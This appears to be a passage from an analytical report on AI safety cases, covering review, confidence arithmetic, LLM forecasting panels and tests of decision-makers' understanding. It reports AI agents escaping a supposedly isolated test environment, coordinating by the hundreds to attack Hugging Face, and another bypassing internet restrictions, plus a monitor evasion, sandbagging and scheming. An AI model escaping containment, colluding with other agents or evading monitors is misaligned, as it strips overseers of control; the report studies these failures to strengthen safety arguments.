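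The most direct evidence on whether these methods work comes from tests in which someone already knows where the errors are. Murray and colleagues planted three false probabilities and their reviewer caught them all, but three is far too few to give a detection rate. The METR staff member who got past Anthropic's monitor showed that an outsider can find a serious weakness, but not how many others remain.

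The DeepMind review provides weaker evidence. It found real problems, but many were already apparent when the reviewers first read the case, so it's hard to say how much the following six weeks of structured review taught them. When they reread their first notes at the end, they also found points they had never followed up, including that DeepMind's argument depends on human oversight and so may not be purely an inability argument. Nobody has asked a second team to review the same case without seeing the first team's findings, which would give some idea of how much a single review misses.

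There appears to be no public evidence yet about dissenting reports. OpenAI hasn't published one or described a decision that one changed. The Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave found had failed to do its job properly. A developer that wants credit for an independent review should therefore say what the reviewers examined and what changed as a result.

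### The isolated environment that was not isolated

Some assumptions go unchallenged because nobody writes them down. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking abilities in an environment it believed was cut off from the outside world. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents had probably carried it out.

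OpenAI's arguments that the test was safe to run and that the agents' scores were meaningful both depended on isolation, so both failed when the isolation did.

The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The assumption of isolation also mattered to the risk, because an estimate of what one agent can do is a poor guide to what hundreds can do together.

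If OpenAI had written "the agents cannot reach the internet" as a sub-claim, a reviewer could have asked for the evidence. A diagram of the network would have been weak evidence, because it shows what the engineers intended. Failed attempts to get out would have been better evidence. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models continually trying to reach the internet, escape from their environment and contact agents they should be isolated from. It also trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use of a model with tools.

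OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone. Its argument had previously depended on the premise that isolation would hold. With monitoring as a second safeguard, a failure of isolation need not lead to harm, provided that the monitoring doesn't fail for the same reason. The change was necessary because repairing one gap had not made the premise true. In September, another agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, and the company paused training of its most capable models.

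A single escape could result from a set-up mistake, which a developer can correct while still claiming that it can contain its models, but repeated escapes are evidence against that claim. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The total could include minor incidents, but if even a few of the others were escapes, OpenAI would have to explain why it had continued to treat isolation as reliable.

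The outside investigation of the July attack also relied on assumptions that are hard to check. Mother Jones reports that two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The main finding, that the agents in the attack escaped and worked together, doesn't depend on every detail of that analysis. The explanation of why they did so is more open to doubt, and OpenAI needs the right one to know whether its repairs will prevent another attack.

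## How much confidence the assembled argument earns

Even a good review leaves some doubts about a safety case, so someone has to judge whether the argument is strong enough to act on. Barrett, Fox and colleagues explain confidence in an argument using a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts that tomorrow will be sunny all day. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, and the past is a fair guide, we can be 95% confident in this one. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, not the weather it predicts.

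A developer might similarly claim that its model has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a major cyber disaster this year. That is a probability of harm. Reviewers might be 95% confident that the claim is true.

Anyone deciding on a release needs both numbers. Suppose the chance of disaster is one in 1,000 if the claim holds, and one in 50 if it doesn't. The overall chance is then

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.002

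or about one in 500, twice what the developer claimed. Half of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the developer cut its one in 1,000 to zero, the other half would remain.

A developer can make a weaker claim to gain more confidence in it. It is hard to be confident that a model poses no cyber risk, but a good argument might earn more confidence in the weaker claim that the chance of losses above $1 billion is at most 1%. When the aim is to establish a probability, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to put it in the claim, because the developer can then change the system or the argument until the argument supports that figure.

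Makers of car electronics and aircraft software can often follow a standard that specifies how much assurance work each level of risk requires. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI in 2025, so developers had to decide for themselves how much was enough.

### Seven components that must all hold

To see how confidence combines, Barrett, Fox and colleagues expanded the branch of the cyber template that deals with novel attacks. Its claim, that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, has three sub-claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five, and the model goes offline within one more. Each sub-claim rests on two components, evidence and a side-claim about that evidence. The argument needs all six of these components and a seventh, the side-claim that the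 three stages follow one another without delay.

They gave the components invented probabilities between 60% and 90%. Multiplied together, these give about 17%. To get 95% overall, with equal confidence in each component, the developer would need about 99.3% in every one:

0.993^7 ≈ 0.95

The other method adds up the doubts about each component. If each of the seven components is 0.7% doubtful, the doubts total 4.9%, so confidence in the whole argument is at least 95.1%. With the invented probabilities, the doubts total 150%, so the lower bound on confidence is zero.

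Multiplying the components' probabilities is valid if the components are independent. Adding their separate chances of failing gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one fails, however they are linked, although Barrett, Fox and colleagues write as if this required independence. The chance equals the sum only if no two components can fail together. If all seven could only fail together, the argument would be as reliable as any one of them.

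| Confidence in each of seven components | Lowest possible total (sum of doubts) | Total if independent (product) | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 48% | 90% |
| 95% | 65% | 70% | 95% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% | 99.3% |

When confidence in each component is high, the two methods nearly agree. When it is low, the links between components matter a great deal. For example, the monitoring, the revisions and the shutdown may all depend on the same team and budget. That team would probably manage all three if it were well run and might fail at all three if it were not, so multiplying the confidence in each component would give too low a figure.

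A low total is also weaker evidence about the system than it seems. The 17% is the chance that the argument works as written, so it doesn't mean that the developer has an 83% chance of missing the seven-day limit. If monitoring takes two days instead of one, a component has failed, but the developer could still meet the limit by revising the safety case quickly.

Both methods can give a more thorough argument a lower score. Suppose a developer supports a claim with four broad sub-claims and is 95% confident in each, which gives a product of 81%. A more careful colleague splits each of these into five narrower ones and is 98% confident in each. The product of all 20 is 67%, although the second argument is easier to check. Either the developer was too confident about the broad sub-claims or the colleague is too cautious about the narrow ones, and the arithmetic can't show which. Bloomfield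 and Rushby let assessors raise the result by hand to reward smaller and better-justified steps, but this brings back the subjective judgement that the calculation was supposed to limit.

A full safety case has far more than seven components. If it had 100 independent ones, 95% confidence in the whole case would require about 99.95% confidence in each. Nobody can honestly claim that much confidence in a forecast of whether executives would take a profitable model offline.

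### Separate lines of argument

A developer can be more confident in a claim when two separate arguments support it and either would be enough. If each has a 90% chance of being sound and they are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The developer can then be at least 99% confident in the claim. Engineers call this a multi-legged argument. In 2003, Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood studied such arguments, particularly how the diversity of the legs affects confidence.

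Real legs usually share something. Suppose both arguments assume that the model did not fail its tests on purpose, and this assumption is 5% doubtful. Each leg still has a 90% chance of being sound if the assumption holds, but neither is any use if it doesn't. Confidence falls to

0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94

A third leg that depends on the same assumption would raise this only to 94.9%, and adding more such legs could never raise it above 95%. If the developer instead reduced the doubt about sandbagging from 5% to 1%, the original two legs would give 98%.

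A tendency for components to fail together therefore has opposite effects in the two kinds of argument. It makes seven components that must all hold more likely to do so than the product of their individual probabilities, but it means two legs supporting the same conclusion give less protection than they seem to.

The imaginary robotics company described by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues shows how easily the legs of an argument can become linked. It uses several tools to check the code its AI agent writes, on the assumption that different tools miss different faults. If two tools each miss 10% of faults, 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both tools miss the same faults. The tools could come to miss the same faults if the agent had helped to write them, so any tool the agent worked on doesn't count towards the company's diversity requirement.

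The same reasoning applies to two pieces of evidence within one leg. A second favourable result helps most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose reviewers are 80% confident in a claim after one favourable test. A second test, using a different method, would come out favourable 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. A favourable result raises their confidence to 92%. If the second test were almost a repeat of the first, it might come out favourable 85% of the time even if the claim is false, and a favourable result would raise their confidence to only 81%.

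### Language models as a panel of estimators

All these calculations need a probability for each component, and many of those probabilities can come only from judgement. The Delphi method is an established way to collect judgements. Experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Barrett, Fox and colleagues had no human experts available, so they ran a panel using only copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

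Fifty panellists were created and assigned 40 roles between them, such as macroeconomist or regulatory policy analyst. Each panellist gave a probability. If the standard deviation of the answers was ten percentage points or more, the panellists saw a summary and answered again, for up to five rounds. The final estimate was an average that gave more weight to panellists whose answers varied less from round to round.

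As a check, the panel answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. All were posted after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the experiment. The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on Metaculus (its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened), even though the humans sometimes had six months' more news. The panellists also tended to disagree more on questions that the panel got wrong, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

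Calibration is only part of good forecasting. If 30% of a set of events happen, someone who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but hasn't identified which events are more likely. The panel tended to avoid extreme answers, which can help calibration without showing much insight.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues then asked how likely it was that each of eight doubts about the cyber template was correct. The panel put seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the doubt that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. It gave only 19% to the doubt that a model might scheme its way past further training. If even one of these doubts is correct, the template has a problem as it stands. Because the panel put the most likely doubt at 73%, the chance that all eight are mistaken is at most 27%, however the doubts are related. Barrett, Fox and colleagues expect a developer to deal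 with most of them before relying on a finished case.

Across ten runs, the estimates typically varied by only four to seven points. Barrett, Fox and colleagues value this consistency because an outside reviewer can repeat the procedure and get a similar answer. But 50 copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same errors, so their estimates can be close together and all wrong. Giving more weight to consistent panellists doesn't fix this, since their estimates can be consistently wrong. The validation also used public events with known outcomes, whereas nobody has a record of which doubts about AI safety cases proved correct. SaferAI's simulated security experts estimated much smaller increases in harm than human experts did, which is a reason for caution when the questions become specialised. For now, Barrett, Fox and colleagues expect developers to use human experts,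 perhaps with AI assistance.

### The case against putting a number on confidence

Engineers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a safety argument. Some use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each statement depends on others. Graydon and Holloway examined such proposals in 2017 and found, as Barrett, Fox and colleagues recount, that the inventors usually illustrated a method with an example instead of testing it by controlled experiment or against historical cases. Some methods could produce implausible results. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

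People who work with safety cases seem wary of quantifying confidence in them. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, five had no clear opinion and one was positive. Some doubted that a single number could capture the qualitative information in a piece of evidence. The supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could supply useful probabilities for them.

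Bloomfield and Rushby think their method escapes the criticism because they apply numbers only to arguments that reviewers have already judged sound, and they combine the numbers cautiously. Neither point answers the complaint about validation. If experts put their doubts at 1% when they should say 10%, the total doubt will be too low however cautiously someone adds it up. Bloomfield and Rushby largely concede this by advising people not to attach much significance to the absolute figures.

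They defend using the estimates for comparison. In the seven-component example, better evidence about monitoring might raise one probability from 60% to 85%, and the total from 17% to 25%. Better evidence about the shutdown might raise another from 80% to 90%, but the total only to 20%. The developer learns that monitoring deserves attention first. This comparison is more reliable than the totals, though it still depends on the estimates for monitoring and shutdown. Because the probabilities are multiplied, the first change raises the total by 42% in relative terms and the second by 12.5%, whatever the other five numbers are.

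Making an estimate can improve an argument even when nobody believes the result. An expert estimating how likely staff are to follow the shutdown procedure must first ask who gives the order and what that person would lose by giving it.

The confidence figure becomes a problem when it is given to someone who wasn't involved in producing it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest giving executives a diagram with ratings for the evidence, the reasoning, the agreement among experts and the numerical confidence. In their example, the numerical confidence is low, and they expect the executive to ask why. An engineer could reply that the method gives low figures for almost any long argument, which may be true but would leave the executive little reason to look at the figure.

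The critics have the better case against using a confidence figure to approve a release, but a much weaker one against the rough estimates engineers use among themselves to decide what to work on.

### What Assurance 2.0 asks for

Bloomfield and Rushby put most of the work before any calculation. The developer first builds a positive case, in which every step either guarantees its conclusion or meets a credibility standard set in advance. Reviewers then build a negative case by looking for defeaters, and the developer answers them or changes the system. Finally, someone assesses the remaining doubts and decides whether to accept them. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they keep the defeaters and how each was handled in the safety case, so that later readers can use this record to judge how much confidence the case deserves.

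Suppose a reviewer objects that the test of the shutdown procedure was unrealistic. If overall confidence were calculated as a number, this open defeater might lower it by a few points. Under Assurance 2.0, it leaves the claim about the shutdown and every claim above it unsupported until someone resolves the objection or accepts it as a residual doubt.

Reviewers also have to judge how much each piece of evidence contributes. If they were 90% confident in a claim before a test and 92% confident afterwards, their confidence is high but the test added little. A test that took them from 40% to 80% added far more. Bloomfield and Rushby offer several measures of this difference. One is the later probability minus the earlier one, which gives 2 points for the first test and 40 for the second. Once the evidence is weighty enough, reviewers treat the claim it supports as true in the argument.

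This keeps the logic simple, but it can hide how small doubts add up. If 100 independent claims each have a 1% chance of being false, the chance that all of them are true is 37%. Assurance 2.0 therefore asks assessors to consider the combined effect of minor doubts at the end, and offers the numerical methods as an extra check. It doesn't say how weighty the evidence must be or how to assess the risk from a residual doubt. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suppose that the answer depends on how much harm the system could do.

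Novel attacks pose a harder problem. Monitoring might miss one, and assessing the remaining risk would require knowing how likely an unforeseen attack is and how much damage it would do. Nobody can estimate either. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest arguing instead that the developer and potential victims could withstand and recover from attacks they had not foreseen, but don't develop the argument.

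It is also unclear how much confidence a developer earns by refuting a defeater. Barrett, Fox and colleagues leave open whether this should only restore the confidence people had before anyone raised the doubt, or increase it. Some increase seems reasonable if the reviewers had allowed for flaws they had not yet looked for, since they have now looked for one and not found it.

They think developers and regulators could more realistically aim for a detailed shared understanding of the risks, and of how rigorously the developer has tried to reduce them, than for a trusted number. Whoever makes the decision would need to share that understanding.

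### Testing the person who decides

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that someone should check directly whether the decision-maker understands the system, because AI tools can now write convincing safety cases and companies are in a hurry. An AI agent may also contribute to the case for its own safety. A coding agent, for example, writes tests and descriptions of its changes that can influence the people who review its code. In the imaginary robotics company's case, such material counts as evidence only if someone independently establishes the same point.

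They propose that the person who makes the decision write a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case whose top-level claim is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". The decision-maker has to understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, what the decision involves, and why the company faces this decision rather than an alternative. For each of these, the decision-maker should be able to do five things. The tests below are some of those for checking understanding of the system.

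| Ability | Test | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Reconstruct the routes to harm with the safety case closed. | The routes match those in the case, or the decision-maker can defend the differences. |
| Explain | Describe the system to a colleague without notes, then answer questions. | The colleague can restate the hazards and controls correctly. |
| Predict | Say what would follow from six changes that an expert has kept secret, such as halving the number of human overseers. | At least five answers are right or well reasoned. |
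| Challenge | Spend 90 minutes looking for new doubts without AI help. | An expert judges at least two to be new and credible. |
| Revise | State what evidence would reverse the recommendation. | Each condition is concrete, measurable and relevant to an important claim. |

Nobody can personally check every part of a large safety case. The statement therefore separates what the decision-maker can explain and defend from what they take on trust, and requires a reason for that trust. A chief executive may rely on a head of technology, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues do not settle what would justify trust along such a chain.

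The decision-maker also lists what they don't understand and notes whether the decision depends on it. The head of product development at a robotics company may not know how a language model works inside, and may not need to. But if the decision depends on the code checks and they can't say how well those checks perform, they must find out, give a good reason to rely on someone else, or decline to decide.

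### Two trials and an unexplained target

In the first trial, four people with different backgrounds spent 12 weeks on the robotics company's plan to use an AI coding agent, some acting as experts and others as decision-makers. They first tried to make the case for releasing the agent for general use, but couldn't. They then limited it to product development, added physical limits on the robots that faulty code could not override, and changed the decision to whether the company should pay for more safety work. Comparing the case with government guidance on human insiders revealed risks it had left out, such as the agent manipulating employees or helping an outsider gain access.

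For the second trial, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues sketched how the method would apply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They read its argument as four claims that must all hold: current techniques can produce superintelligence, it would not be aligned with human survival, it would overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure would be final. They noted that a government deciding whether to sign the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would need two more claims to hold, which they thought the book argues for much less fully: that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe, and that it is needed now.

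Both trials suggest that the method can help people find weaknesses in an argument, but neither shows that it can be used to assess whether a decision-maker understands one. The team devised the tests for the robotics company but never gave them to anyone, and it produced no Personal Understanding Statement for the book. It had also listed eight tests for the safety argument itself, but had not yet developed the only one about revising the argument. No second team worked on the robotics case without the method, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the method rather than from 12 weeks of careful attention.

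The robotics case also contains a precise number that nobody justified. Its top-level claim is that the coding agent has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, where unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty. The team allowed one in 20,000 for harm caused by malicious people, one in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes and one in 40,000 for scheming. These add up to one in 10,000, but the team then let harm through the robots' code use up the whole scheming allowance, which left nothing for scheming that harms the company's own systems.

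The team acknowledged that it had not derived the one in 10,000 target or assessed how confident anyone should be in the claim. For a target this low, the confidence could matter more than the target. If the company were 95% sure of the claim, and a false claim meant a one in 100 chance of harm, the overall chance of harm would be about one in 1,700.

The list of gaps in understanding did expose the problem. It shows that the decision-maker did not understand at all how the target was derived, and that the decision depended on that derivation. Nobody had derived the figure, so the decision-maker could not rely on someone else's understanding either.
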